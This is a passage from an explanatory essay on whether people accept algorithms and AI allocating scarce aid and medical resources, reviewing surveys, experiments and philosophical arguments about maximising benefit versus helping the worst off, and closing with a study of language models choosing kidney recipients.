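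Liberals were also more likely than conservatives to think the algorithm fairer than parents' requests (62% against 32%), but the two groups did not split this way when comparing it with counsellors. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* reports that conservatives trust AI less because they see it as riskier. If that fully explained the split, conservatives should have preferred counsellors to the algorithm by a similar margin. It seems more likely that many conservatives wanted parents to decide, and would have resisted a human official nearly as much as an algorithm.

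### What parents thought after reading about bias

Parents in the survey were then told that, a year after adopting the algorithm, the district discovered that it lacked grades and test scores from students' previous districts. As a result, the algorithm had wrongly rated children who moved often as low need and never recommended them for a tutor. Many of these children came from poorer families.

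Before this update, 63% of parents called the algorithm fairer. Afterwards, 43% said the district should use it. Of its original supporters, 37% now opposed it, but most stayed with it even though they knew it was failing some of the poorest children.

Parents more exposed to the harm were more likely to change their minds. About 44% of the original supporters with household incomes below $30,000 turned against the algorithm, compared with 36% of those with incomes above $100,000. The gap by education was slightly larger, and political ideology made no significant difference. The income gap is modest, but it is consistent with the British evidence that people who don't claim benefits overestimate how willing claimants are to let an AI decide. A majority unaffected by the errors could keep an algorithm in place despite objections from the people harmed.

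The size of the fall is harder to interpret, because parents learned about a flaw in the algorithm but heard nothing about the flaws of counsellors, who may also know little about a child who has just arrived. Parents also had to choose between the faulty algorithm and the old method. They could not choose the obvious remedy, which was to get the missing records or have a person assess new students.

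### How good a program has to be

At first, British participants found it much less acceptable for a machine than for human staff to prioritize hospital waiting lists. In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?* (2024), Rolison, Gooding and colleagues asked 771 people how acceptable it was for a given decision-maker to choose who gets seen first. Each person judged either human staff or an autonomous computer program. Human staff scored 3.95 out of 5 and the program 2.93.

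An earlier round with 50 people suggests why. When asked what would put them off, 16 mentioned communication, 11 the ability to think flexibly about a case, 10 errors, and only two empathy. Twelve said a program would be better at avoiding bias, and nobody named this as a human strength.

The researchers then tested how much each of these qualities was worth. They showed 300 people a series of imaginary referral centres, run either by staff or by programs, with one to five stars for each quality from an independent panel. Participants rated how appropriate it was for each centre to decide. When the stars were equal, a human centre scored 0.31 points higher than a program. Dividing that advantage by the value of a star shows how much better a program has to be to make it up:

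| Quality | Rise in rating for each star | Extra stars a program needs to match human staff |
|---|---|---|
| Making no errors | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| Being free of bias | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| Flexible thinking and communication | 0.22 | 1.4 |
| Emotional experience, such as compassion | 0.14 | 2.2 |

A program with four stars for accuracy or impartiality therefore did at least as well as a human centre with three stars for everything. Raising a program's compassion rating from three stars to the maximum of five was not enough to match the human centre. In two further studies, people compared a program directly with human staff, and better performance by the program again reversed the preference for humans.

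The human advantage was about one point when people knew nothing about performance and about a third of a point when they did. The questions differed slightly, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the initial hostility may have come from what people assumed about programs. This is encouraging for an agency with a good system, but less so if the agency can't prove the system is good. No independent panel can yet rate how well an agency predicts the benefit of a food ration. The UK's liver score shows how hard it can be to check such predictions, because it was used for years before outsiders demonstrated that its predictions for cancer patients were implausible.

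### Choosing an algorithm and preferring a person's decisions

People may also prefer that an algorithm decide, but think less of its decisions afterwards. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) had participants earn money by completing tasks and then choose whether a person or an algorithm would redistribute it. More than 200 people in Britain and Germany took part, according to the University of Portsmouth's *Ruled by robots* (2024). Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?* reports that 64% chose the algorithm. Yet participants thought better of people's decisions.

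These answers are compatible. Someone who expects to be treated as an average case might reasonably choose consistency before a decision, then judge the result by how much money they received and what they think they deserved. Chugunova and Luhan found that ratings depended mostly on participants' own interests and ideals of fairness.

Participants tolerated decisions that departed from their own ideal, as long as some recognisable principle could explain them. Suppose one person earned £8 and another £4. Someone who thinks both should keep their earnings might still accept giving each £6, because an equal split also follows a principle. A split of £3 and £9 follows neither principle, and participants reacted strongly against decisions of that kind.

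If the same is true of aid, people could accept an allocation algorithm that doesn't use their preferred rule, as long as its results make sense under some rule they recognise. In Lebanon, a proxy means test produced different decisions for families with almost the same income, and they concluded that selection was luck. A ranking by expected benefit could easily look just as arbitrary, even when the calculation is correct.

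### What the algorithm is compared with

Studies disagree partly because they offer different alternatives to the algorithm. Johnson and Zhang compared the same algorithm with four other methods, and support for it ranged from about 55% to 81% depending on the alternative. Parents were randomly assigned to the comparisons, so this is good evidence that the alternative itself made the difference. Johnson and Zhang also varied the racial make-up of the imaginary district, but parents' fairness ratings did not differ with it.

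The 81% reflects a dislike of lotteries as well as approval of the algorithm. In other experiments, most people avoided a lottery if they could see the alternative as non-random, even when both gave the same odds. This weakens the case for settling close decisions about refugee rations by an open lottery, but doesn't refute it, because the American parents believed there was a better way to find needy students, and an agency with poor data may have no better way to choose.

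But the alternative can't explain everything. The American algorithm narrowly beat school counsellors, while the British program lost clearly to hospital staff. The stakes may explain some of this difference. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* found that people avoid algorithms more often when a mistake would have serious consequences. Missing a place on a hospital waiting list can do more harm than missing out on a tutor, and missing a food ration can do more harm than either. If stakes do matter in this way, people would be most reluctant to use an algorithm for the decisions where a more accurate one could save the most lives.

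The British participants also judged one decider at a time, whereas the American parents had to compare two. People who rate a program by itself may measure it against an ideal doctor, while a direct comparison reminds them of the weaknesses of real staff. An aid agency deciding whether to adopt a system has to compare it with real staff.

### How hard the method is to understand

The AI & Society study suggests that people dislike algorithms because they can't understand them. This fits the complaints of Sarah Meredith, who was told she wouldn't understand the liver score. It would also help explain the American result, because Johnson and Zhang told parents what the algorithm predicted and what information it used.

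A link between two attitudes does not show which causes the other, since someone who dislikes algorithms for another reason may be quicker to call them incomprehensible. Experiments that give people an explanation test this better. In surveys summarised in The Living Library's *Do people like algorithms?*, a brief account of the data behind an algorithm significantly affected the preferences of a large share of people. But at least a third clearly preferred either a human or an algorithm, and brief information in favour of the other did not change their preference.

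Explanations can also reduce support. The American parents who read about the missing school records understood the algorithm better, and many turned against it. An agency that explains a ranking by expected value should expect some people to stop suspecting favouritism and others to object when they learn that the ranking puts them last because helping them costs more.

People may also prefer a formula they couldn't reproduce if they distrust the alternative, as many excluded households in Niger did.

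### Whose bias people have in mind

People commonly think machines are more impartial than humans, but this belief alone doesn't make them want a machine to decide. In one series of experiments on scarce resources, participants valued impartiality and thought AI more capable of it, but still preferred human decision-makers. The preference reversed when the researchers drew attention to human bias.

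Bigman, Yam and colleagues (2021) similarly found during the COVID-19 pandemic that emphasising racial and economic inequality in medical outcomes made people more willing to have an algorithm decide which patients to treat first.

Together with the American survey, these results suggest that people become less supportive of whichever decider's bias they have just read about. Support for machines rose when people's attention was drawn to human bias and fell when it was drawn to a machine's bias. Public opinion on an aid algorithm might therefore depend heavily on whether the latest scandal involved a corrupt official or a faulty model. A fairer test would give people the error rates of both human and machine deciders for the same group of applicants.

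Most of Chugunova and Luhan's participants chose the algorithm, but not because they were concerned about biased decisions. They may have wanted consistency, or not wanted a stranger to judge what they had earned.

### Winning and losing

In *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) ran an online experiment in which 929 people judged AI decisions in four allocation scenarios, some more mechanical and others calling for more human judgement. The researchers varied whether the outcome was favourable, meaning that the decision went the way the person wanted, and whether the AI's transparency was low, balanced or high. Outcome favourability was the strongest predictor of how fair people thought the decision was.

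In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), Wang, Harper and Zhu found that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and that this mattered more to their ratings than whether the algorithm was described as very biased against particular groups. The American parents had no personal stake, which may be one reason why news of bias swayed so many of them.

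Gabi Schaap, who has studied how people choose between human and algorithmic decision-makers, argues in an interview with AIhub that people choose whichever brings them the greatest gain or the most control. He therefore expects them to turn to algorithms as algorithms improve. That may be true when people choose a service for themselves, but it doesn't carry over easily to aid. A more accurate algorithm can raise the total benefit of aid while taking help away from particular people, who would have no selfish reason to welcome the improvement.

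Everyone judged an AI in the experiment by Esch and colleagues, so it can't show whether losing to a machine feels worse than losing to a person. To find that out, researchers would have to vary both. These invented fairness ratings, out of 5, show what they might see:

| | Person decides | AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Participant gets the help | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Participant is refused | 2.8 | 2.2 |

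If half the participants get help, the average rating is 3.5 for a person and 3.15 for the AI, a gap of 0.35. If only one in ten gets help, the averages fall to 2.94 and 2.39, and the gap widens to 0.55. The AI would look worse in the second programme because more people went without help, even though nobody had changed their mind about it. A poll about a well-funded programme could therefore be a poor guide to opinion after deep budget cuts.

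For legitimacy, the bottom row matters most.

### Imagined refusals and real ones

Almost everyone in these experiments judged a decision that would never affect them. Chugunova and Luhan's participants had real money at stake, but their next meal didn't depend on it. People who read a short description of a ranking see a general method applied to strangers, while a person refused aid under that ranking has to find another way to eat and knows of circumstances it didn't account for, such as a job lost last month.

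Not all of the few results from outside the laboratory show more hostility to machine decisions. In a field experiment during ordinary work at an Alibaba warehouse, employees who received their lists of items to collect from a computer thought the lists fairer than those who received them from a human manager, and they picked almost 20% more efficiently. But getting an unwelcome list does a worker much less harm than being refused a ration does to someone who needs aid.

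Benefit claimants were somewhat warier of AI than other people, but households in Niger that formulas had excluded were not especially hostile to the formulas. People who actually lose out are therefore not always angrier than survey respondents, but a favourable survey doesn't show that they would consent. An agency would have to ask them, preferably before it removes the alternative.

### The rule people expect a machine to follow

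Even when an experiment changes only whether a human or a machine decides, participants may also assume that the decision is made differently. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, found that people expect an algorithm to maximise some measured outcome more than they expect a human to. People object to maximising when a decision involves a moral trade-off, so they disapprove of algorithms making such decisions.

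Someone who reads that "an algorithm" will allocate livers or food may therefore picture a system that only adds up benefits, even if the researchers meant one that ranks people by need. Their answer then reflects a dislike of allocating by total benefit. Dietvorst and Bartels found that people also objected to human employees trained to maximise outcomes, which a dislike of machines can't explain.

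People who expect an AI to maximise expected value would be right about one that allocates aid this way. Making the AI more accurate or easier to understand would not remove an objection to maximising, and neither would having a person do the same calculation. Public acceptance therefore depends largely on how many people object to maximising when they know it will save more lives.

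## Experiments on whether people object to the maximising rule

Much of the research on maximising is about whether someone may kill one person to save five. Utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall, counting everyone equally, usually permits this. An aid agency rarely faces that choice. It decides which strangers to help first, so a person who would refuse to kill might still want the agency to do as much good as it can.

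### Harming people and helping strangers

Psychologists treat instrumental harm and impartial helping as separate parts of utilitarianism. Instrumental harm means hurting an innocent person for a greater good, and impartial helping means giving strangers' interests the same weight as those of family and friends. People who accept instrumental harm are only slightly more likely than others to accept impartial helping.

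Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, tested 1,030 people in Britain using dilemmas about harming and helping others. Participants read a dilemma and said what should be done. They then saw a recommendation from either a human expert or an AI and rated how much they trusted the adviser. In one harm dilemma, someone could smother a crying baby to stop enemy soldiers from finding the other people hiding in a cellar. In one helping dilemma, a man could give his savings to a malaria charity or help buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school.

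| | Instrumental harm | Impartial helping |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who favoured the utilitarian option | 45% | 22% |
| Participants who favoured the other option | 47% | 67% |
| Trust in advisers who recommended the utilitarian option | Lower | Lower |
| The same, allowing for whether participants agreed with the advice | Still lower | No clear difference |

Participants distrusted advisers who recommended killing even when they agreed with the advice, whereas they distrusted advisers who recommended helping strangers only because they disagreed with it. People may therefore disagree with the choices of an AI that allocates aid impartially without concluding that it is dangerous. But participants trusted the AI less than the human in both kinds of dilemma, even when the advice was identical.

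The 22% probably understates support for impartial aid, because in both helping dilemmas the decision-maker had to choose between strangers and someone close to them, such as a lonely mother. An aid agency usually chooses among strangers. People also seem to expect more impartiality from officials than from friends. Myers and Everett describe an earlier experiment in which 23,000 people in 22 countries had more trust in political leaders who wanted to send medicine wherever in the world it would do the most good than in those who wanted to reserve it for their own citizens.

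Taking aid away from people who already have it is harder to classify. When WFP stopped feeding some households in Kakuma and raised the rations of others, it moved food from one group to another but did not use anyone's hunger as a means of helping others. In a similar dilemma from a separate experiment by Myers and Everett, someone can redirect oxygen after an explosion on a submarine, from a level with one unconscious person to a level with several injured people. In this dilemma and another like it, where a death was a side effect of saving others, 70% of answers favoured saving the larger number, compared with 42% when the killing was the means of saving them.

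Most people may therefore accept moving a scarce resource to where it saves more lives. However, the submarine dilemma leaves out the conflict between benefit and need, because nobody in it is clearly worse off than the others.

People also expected an AI to be utilitarian. In another experiment, 377 participants compared four advisers on whether a man should kill one colleague to save the rest. When asked which adviser was most likely to be an AI, 48.5% picked the one who always recommended killing. Participants most trusted the adviser who never recommended killing. They gave the lowest ratings to an adviser who changed its answer when the decision-maker was a woman but not when the number of people saved rose from 5 to 1,000. So participants rated a consistent maximiser above an adviser whose answers followed no sensible principle.

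### Choosing a rule without knowing who will gain

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose the rules of a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will have in it. He thought they would choose rules that favour the worst off. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise the average, since that gives each person the highest expected value.

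Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested this in five online experiments with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a game with three other players and an AI assistant. The players harvested trees from four fields, some much denser than others, and more trees meant a bigger bonus. The participant chose whether the assistant would help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible. It could collect more in the dense fields, so maximising helped the players who were already ahead. These invented harvests show the choice:

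| | Poorest field | Second poorest | Second richest | Richest field | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 65 |
| Assistant helps the worst off | 9 | 14 | 20 | 30 | 73 |
| Assistant maximises | 5 | 10 | 28 | 38 | 81 |

A player with an equal chance of getting each field can expect 73 ÷ 4 = 18.25 trees if the assistant helps the worst off, and 81 ÷ 4 = 20.25 if it maximises. Someone who wanted only the highest expected bonus would choose maximising.

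Most participants who didn't know their field chose to help the worst off. In four of the five experiments, their odds of doing so were between 2.2 and 9.3 times those of participants who knew their field. The second experiment found an odds ratio of 2.6. At that ratio, if half of the people who knew their field chose to help the worst off, 72% of those who didn't know would do the same.

Fear of getting the poorest field explains little of this. In the first experiment, participants' attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% of the variation in their choices, while whether they mentioned fairness when explaining their choices accounted for 51.2%. But they may have mentioned fairness to justify choices they had made for other reasons. Participants also favoured the worst off when they knew the other players were computer programs, which have no use for a bonus.

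After the game, participants learned which field they would have in another round and chose again. In the second experiment, some of those who had originally chosen without knowing their field could now earn more by switching rules. In this group, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst off kept their choice, compared with 29% of those who had chosen to maximise. This is a small test of legitimacy, but the extra round was hypothetical, and the most anyone could earn from the harvest was £1.50.

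The two rules also conflict more sharply in the game than in cash programmes, where helping the poorest can often maximise benefit. The game is closer to the example of the town and the besieged district.

Participants could not combine the rules. Weidinger and colleagues note that in some earlier experiments on distributing income, people favoured guaranteeing a minimum for the worst off and maximising above that level.

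### Fewer food-stamp applications for a fairer share

GetCalFresh is an online service that helps Californians apply for food stamps, the federal benefit that poor Americans use to buy food. In San Diego it spends about $400 a day on search advertisements. About 23% of adults in poverty there mainly speak Spanish at home, but Spanish speakers cost more to reach.

For *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023) ran trial campaigns to estimate how many people would apply each day under different budgets. The third row of the table follows from their other figures:

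| Share of budget for Spanish ads | English-speaking applicants | Spanish-speaking applicants | Total | Spanish speakers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 3 | 39 | 8% |
| 20% | 30 | 5 | 35 | 14% |
| About 42% | 24 | 7 | 31 | 23% |
| All | 7 | 13 | 20 | 65% |

Raising Spanish speakers' share of applicants to 23% would therefore cost about eight applications a day, a fifth of the total.

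The researchers then asked Democrats and Republicans across the United States to choose between pairs of options like these. About 600 of the 1,532 respondents saw options based on the real advertising costs. After adjusting the results to match the US population, Koenecke and colleagues estimated that 26% to 27% of Democrats and 46% to 48% of Republicans preferred the option with the most applications to any other. A majority in each party would give up some applications so that more Spanish speakers applied.

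Fewer people would accept the full drop in applications needed to reach a 23% share. Given a choice between that option and the one with the most applications, at the costs in the table, 58% of Republicans and 37% of Democrats chose the one with the most applications.

Some Republicans may have been favouring English speakers rather than efficiency. Other respondents saw invented costs that made English speakers more expensive to reach, and among them Republicans were still the most likely to want as many English-speaking applicants as possible. Most Republicans did not want this, but the result suggests that true support for maximising is somewhat lower than the measured support.

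A programmer might try to reproduce the public's compromise by giving each Spanish-speaking applicant extra weight, as an agency could give extra weight to deaths averted in the besieged district. If w is that weight and x is the share of the budget spent on Spanish ads, the value of an option is

(36 − 29x) + w(3 + 10x) = 36 + 3w + (10w − 29)x

The best choice is to spend nothing on Spanish ads if w is below 2.9, because the last term is then negative, and to spend everything on them if w is above 2.9. Many respondents chose a mixed budget, even though no fixed weight makes that the single best option. They may have cared about the balance between the groups, or given each additional Spanish-speaking applicant less weight as more applied. A system that followed their preferences would need to do the same.

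GetCalFresh later changed its advertising to bring the Spanish-speaking share close to 23%. Some respondents received welfare benefits or spoke Spanish, but the researchers could not afford to translate the survey or aim it at people on food stamps.

A smaller American poll found even less support for maximising. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), 144 people chose how to allocate a limited supply of free rides to court, which help people avoid jail for missing a hearing. The rides were for an imaginary district where Black residents tended to live farther from the courthouse. Only 19% of respondents preferred the allocation that would keep the most people out of jail. The most common choice was an allocation that matched the racial make-up of the population.

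Both polls tested views on giving each group a fair share, which is different from ranking applicants by need. A respondent could want Spanish speakers to get 23% of the places without wanting to put the hungriest applicants first.

### How predictions change people's priorities

*Just Resource Allocation?*, by Kube, Das and colleagues, examines a more direct conflict between need and expected results. They asked Americans recruited online to choose which of two homeless households should get a place in transitional housing, which provides a stable home and support for an extended period. The other household would go to an emergency shelter. A model trained on records from St. Louis had predicted each household's risk of needing homeless services again within two years, both with transitional housing and with only a shelter.

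In the last part of the experiment, 179 participants saw only the predicted risks and had no instructions about whom to favour. Of these, 67 consistently chose the more vulnerable household, meaning the one at greater risk if it went to a shelter. Another 94 consistently chose the household with the better predicted outcome in transitional housing. The other 18 followed neither rule consistently.

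Their choices depended heavily on whether they had seen such predictions earlier in the experiment, which the researchers had decided at random:

| | Favoured the better outcome | Favoured the more vulnerable household |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen predictions earlier | 82 (65%) | 44 (35%) |
| Had not seen predictions earlier | 12 (34%) | 23 (66%) |

Seeing predictions seems to have led about a third of people to change their priorities. Only 35 people in the comparison had not seen them earlier, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In the job-coaching study with Zurich students, by contrast, an argument about cost-effectiveness did not detectably change how fair people thought an allocation was. Showing people numbers about results may influence them more than giving them a reason to care about results.

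However, as with Austria's jobseeker score, a good predicted outcome does not imply a large benefit. A household whose risk would be low with or without transitional housing gains nothing from it, but someone choosing by best outcome would rank that household above one whose risk would fall from high to medium. The experiment therefore shows a shift towards rewarding likely success, and only part of that shift would count as ranking by benefit.

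Predictions also made disagreements clearer. In an earlier task, some participants saw only descriptions of the households. In this group, people who later favoured better outcomes and people who later favoured vulnerable households both picked the household with the better outcome in about four pairs out of ten. Among participants who also saw predictions, those who favoured outcomes picked that household in an average of 6.8 pairs out of ten, compared with 2.7 for those who favoured vulnerability.

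More precise predictions would reveal more of these conflicts. Kube and colleagues drew random pairs of households from the real records and checked how often the two rules disagreed. The rules disagreed in 1.5% of pairs when risks were labelled only low, medium or high, and in 33.5% when exact probabilities were used. An AI with detailed predictions would therefore have to choose between the rules much more often than a caseworker using rough categories.

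### The sickest patients and the best prognosis

Doctors put more weight on results than the public does. Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues (2016), in *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*, surveyed 1,267 people in Switzerland, including lay people, general practitioners and medical students. Respondents judged ten principles for allocating 100 kidneys among 500 patients, 500 hospital beds among 2,500 people with flu, and 1,000 hip replacements among 5,000 patients. The principles included putting the sickest first, using a waiting list, favouring patients with the best prognosis, and drawing lots.

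For kidney transplants, 84% of lay people called it fair to put the sickest first, and 70% approved of a waiting list. On average they were neutral about prognosis, defined in the survey as favouring those likely to live longest because of the transplant, but 80% of general practitioners called that fair. When lay people had to name the single fairest principle, they chose the sickest first in all three cases.

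Medical students gave similar answers to general practitioners, so long experience of treating patients can't be the main reason for the difference. Medical training may teach people to notice how much a treatment achieves, or medicine may attract people who already do.

About 75% of general practitioners also called it fair to give kidneys to the sickest first. Since 80% approved of allocating by prognosis, at least about 55% must have approved of both principles, which can favour different patients. As in the British liver survey, the doctors did not have to decide which principle matters more.

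Seventy-three percent of general practitioners called it fair to allocate kidneys by a combination of age, prognosis and a lottery. Swiss law also combines principles. It gives organs first to patients whose lives are in immediate danger, however much others would benefit, and then to those who would benefit most.

### Vaccines for 500 of 1,000 nurses

People can look much more supportive of maximising when the alternative is a lottery. *Lottery or Triage?* (Thomas, Roope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,380 people in 14 countries, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, when COVID-19 vaccines were scarce. Participants imagined a clinic with 1,000 nurses and 500 doses. Half read that the clinic would draw names at random. The others read that independent doctors would study the nurses' medical histories and choose the 500 they believed would "most benefit". Participants rated only the method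 they had read about, from 0 (strongly disagree that it is appropriate) to 100 (strongly agree).

| | Doctors choose who benefits most | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 countries | 61 | 37 |
| Chile | 51 | 21 |
| France | 54 | 22 |
| United Kingdom | 66 | 34 |
| United States | 64 | 50 |
| China | 69 | 61 |
| India | 70 | 62 |

The doctors' average rating was higher in every country, although the difference was not statistically reliable in China, India or Uganda. Support for the lottery varied much more between countries than support for the doctors did, so an agency working in several countries could not assume that people in all of them view lotteries the same way.

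The result is weaker evidence for maximising than it looks. The two descriptions differed in who decided as well as in the rule, so people may have liked leaving the choice to independent doctors. In this case, the people in most need are also mostly those who would benefit most. A nurse with a lung disease is in more danger from the virus, so probably has more to gain from a vaccine. Thomas and colleagues did not ask about doctors who would pass over the nurses in most danger because the vaccine worked better in others.

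In a cited survey of 515 people, saving the most lives and treating the sickest first were the most popular of eight allocation principles, and lotteries were the least popular.

Another study they describe looked at people who missed out on a vaccine at first. They were 22% more likely to refuse it later if they had lost a lottery than if they hadn't been told how the first recipients were chosen. Refusal was higher still under some rules that put high-risk groups first. Some who refused may have been protesting, but others may have concluded that they were at low risk and didn't need the vaccine.

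### How the wording changes the trade-off people accept

Respondents in the food-stamp survey mostly turned down the budget that produced the most applications. The same respondents gave nearly opposite answers when Koenecke and colleagues asked whether they would help one Spanish speaker or several English speakers to apply. Most people in both parties chose the English speakers, whether there were three of them or six.

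Based on the budget figures, moving money to Spanish ads loses about three English speakers for each Spanish speaker gained, so asking people to choose between six English speakers and one Spanish speaker overstated the loss. But people also chose the English speakers when the question offered only three. A choice between one person and three draws attention to the number helped and doesn't show what happens to each group when an agency makes the same choice every day. Someone can reasonably prefer to help the three in a single case and still object to a policy that leaves Spanish speakers with only 8% of the places.

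Describing a rule in words may also matter. In one of their five experiments, Weidinger and colleagues replaced the descriptions of the assistant's rules with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", but kept the charts of who would get what. Participants who didn't know which field was theirs were then no longer clearly more likely to help the worst off than those who did. With only 235 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but people may think less about fairness when the rules aren't described in words.

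People's priorities also depend on the type of aid. *Who Gets What, According to Whom?* (2021) reports that respondents did not want older people to suffer pain or homelessness, but would put younger people first for education or life-saving treatment. A single set of weights for every type of aid would therefore misrepresent what these respondents wanted.

Most people in these experiments wanted total benefit to count, and many would accept a smaller total to protect the worst off or give each group a fair share. How much they would give up is much less certain. In the food-stamp survey, a majority would give up some applications, but the parties split over giving up a fifth of them. Nearly half of the prospective jurors in the colon-cancer experiment chose to save the most lives, so a sizeable minority will also object if an agency gives up too much total benefit. None of these experiments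 measured how many extra deaths people who depend on aid would accept for a fairer distribution.

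## Whether objections should change the rule, and what an AI's values must include

Even if an agency knew exactly how much total benefit its public would give up for fairness, it would still have to decide whether the public is right and how much that matters.

### Objections as evidence of bias

On one view, a rule can be unpopular and correct, and the agency should treat objections to it as errors. Some of the evidence supports this. People favour members of their own group. Respondents in the food-stamp survey also gave nearly opposite answers when the wording changed, and such answers are a weak reason to let more children die.

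Persad (2017), in *Public Preferences About Fairness and the Ethics of Allocating Scarce Medical Interventions*, gives two reasons why surveys can't settle who should get help. First, majorities can be wrong. When slavery was legal in the United States, a survey might well have found that most people would deny scarce medicine to enslaved people. Second, people who are asked how to allocate medicine think about the question rather than look up what others answered, so surveys rely on moral reasoning and can't replace it. Persad thinks the same of surveys of doctors, who are experts in medicine but not in how a society should weigh its members' claims.

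Persad also thinks that the popular rule of treating the sickest first comes close to a factual mistake, because people may assume that everyone else can be saved later. That assumption is reasonable in a brief shortage. But if two patients but only one dose arrive each month, a patient who waits may become next month's sickest. Humanitarian aid has been short for years, so the same doubt applies to ranking aid recipients by need.

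The Condorcet jury theorem offers a mathematical argument for listening to the majority anyway. If people decide independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority of a large group is very likely to be right. With 101 people, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each person is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. The argument therefore works only if people are better than chance at moral questions and judge them independently, which a shared bias would prevent. Persad concludes that a principle's unpopularity is a reason to re-examine it but does not refute it.

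An agency that dismisses objections as bias can also miss correct ones. WFP attributed the unrest in Kakuma partly to misinformation, but refugee leaders were right that the system had put some orphans in the wrong category.

### Rules that people could reasonably accept

A second view is that a rule must be justifiable to each person who lives under it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed it in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his account, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. To test a rule, we compare each person's complaint against it with other people's complaints against the alternatives. Small complaints from many people don't add up to a large one. Someone who would die of appendicitis could therefore reject Oregon's first list, no matter how many people would go without a tooth cap as a result.

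The test is harder to apply to the example of the town and the besieged district. Allowing for the convoy's chance of arriving, aid lowers a district child's risk of death by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 2 for a town child. A district child therefore has a stronger complaint about being left out than any town child, so the district should come first, even though the same money covers five times as many children in the town.

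However, some philosophers measure complaints by what happens to people instead of by their risk beforehand. On that view, a child who dies in the town has as strong a complaint as one who dies in the district. Scanlon allows the number of people affected to break ties between equal complaints, which here means aiding the town. Both versions of the test depend on what people could reasonably reject, which a poll doesn't measure.

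Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, offered a more practical approach in the 1990s. They thought that fair-minded people would go on disagreeing about how to ration health care, so institutions needed a process that the losers could accept. They set four conditions:

- The institution publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
- The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would consider relevant to meeting needs with limited resources.
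- People can challenge decisions, and the institution revises them when new evidence or arguments emerge.
- Someone makes sure that the institution meets the other three conditions.

The UK liver score failed the first and third conditions when Sarah Meredith could get neither an explanation nor an appeal. A published expected-value rule could meet all four conditions and still leave the besieged district with no aid, which is the main weakness of judging a rule only by its process.

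### Consent as an input to the calculation

A defender of expected value can take objections seriously without giving up the calculation, because distrust does harm. Refugees in Kakuma gave false answers in a survey they feared, and a tenth of respondents in the British liver survey said that AI would make them less likely to donate organs. In a case where funding only the town would avert 20 deaths and a compromise would avert 17, the compromise does more good if funding only the town would drive away more than 15% of the agency's donations. Persad gives a similar example from medicine. It might be right to exclude patients with very poor prospects from transplants, but if their families' anger weakened the whole system, a less ideal rule could be the best one available.

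The objection is that this treats consent as a mere tool. The agency would owe people an explanation only when explaining improves results. Their objections would count in proportion to the trouble they could cause, so donors would matter far more than refugees who can't leave their camp. If hiding the rule were easier than changing it, the agency would have reason to hide it.

One reply is that secrets come out, and distrust of one agency's AI spreads to others. An agency with a firm policy of openness will probably do more good over time than one that calculates each time whether to be honest. Another reply is that being heard is good for people in itself, so the calculation can count it as a benefit as well as a means to other benefits.

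These replies show that openness will usually maximize expected value, but they don't guarantee it, especially for a powerless group that journalists can't reach. Anyone who thinks refugees are owed a hearing regardless of its expected value would have to require the AI to give them one, as a fixed rule outside the calculation.

### When public preferences should count

Persad gives public attitudes a larger role in putting a rule into practice than in deciding what is right. Philosophers disagree about how much those attitudes matter even in practice. John Rawls thought a just policy had to be one that real people could sustain, so a rule that needed unlimited altruism could not be just. G. A. Cohen thought human weakness limits what we can achieve but doesn't change what is fair.

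Rawls also argued that officials must justify basic decisions with reasons that others could reasonably accept. Suppose an official thinks a lottery is the right way to allocate a medicine, but many people reasonably prefer a queue. On Rawls's view, the official has to answer their arguments, whereas the opposing view holds that the official should simply do what is right. Persad adds that a morally flawed rule that is easy to introduce may still be a worse choice than a morally better rule that is hard to introduce.

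His own proposal for scarce medical treatment combines several principles, and he accepts that some other combinations would also be reasonable, such as those giving more or less priority to very young children. But he rules out allocating life-saving treatment by wealth, race, gender or religion, however popular that might be. This suggests letting the public choose among defensible ways to weigh these principles, but not add an indefensible criterion. For example, Californians could decide how many food-stamp applications to give up so that more Spanish speakers apply, but they could not decide that Spanish speakers matter less.

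### How language models choose between patients

Language models already have tendencies when they choose between people, whether or not anyone intended them. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models from 2024 and 2025 with people who had chosen which of two patients should get a kidney.

In 14 pairs that differed in age, drinking and number of dependents, the models usually favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers, as most people did. Choices differed more when these factors conflicted. People generally put age ahead of drinking but would sometimes choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had also had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, however much the patients differed in other factors.

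The models also gave nearly the same answer every time. About 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's. When participants could flip a coin instead of choosing, people did so fairly often and the models rarely did.

When one model makes every decision, this consistency can exclude a group of patients entirely, even if people are closely divided about whom to favour. Suppose 60% of doctors would favour one type of patient and 40% the other. If different doctors decide, the second type gets 40% of the kidneys, but if a model always follows the majority, the second type gets none.

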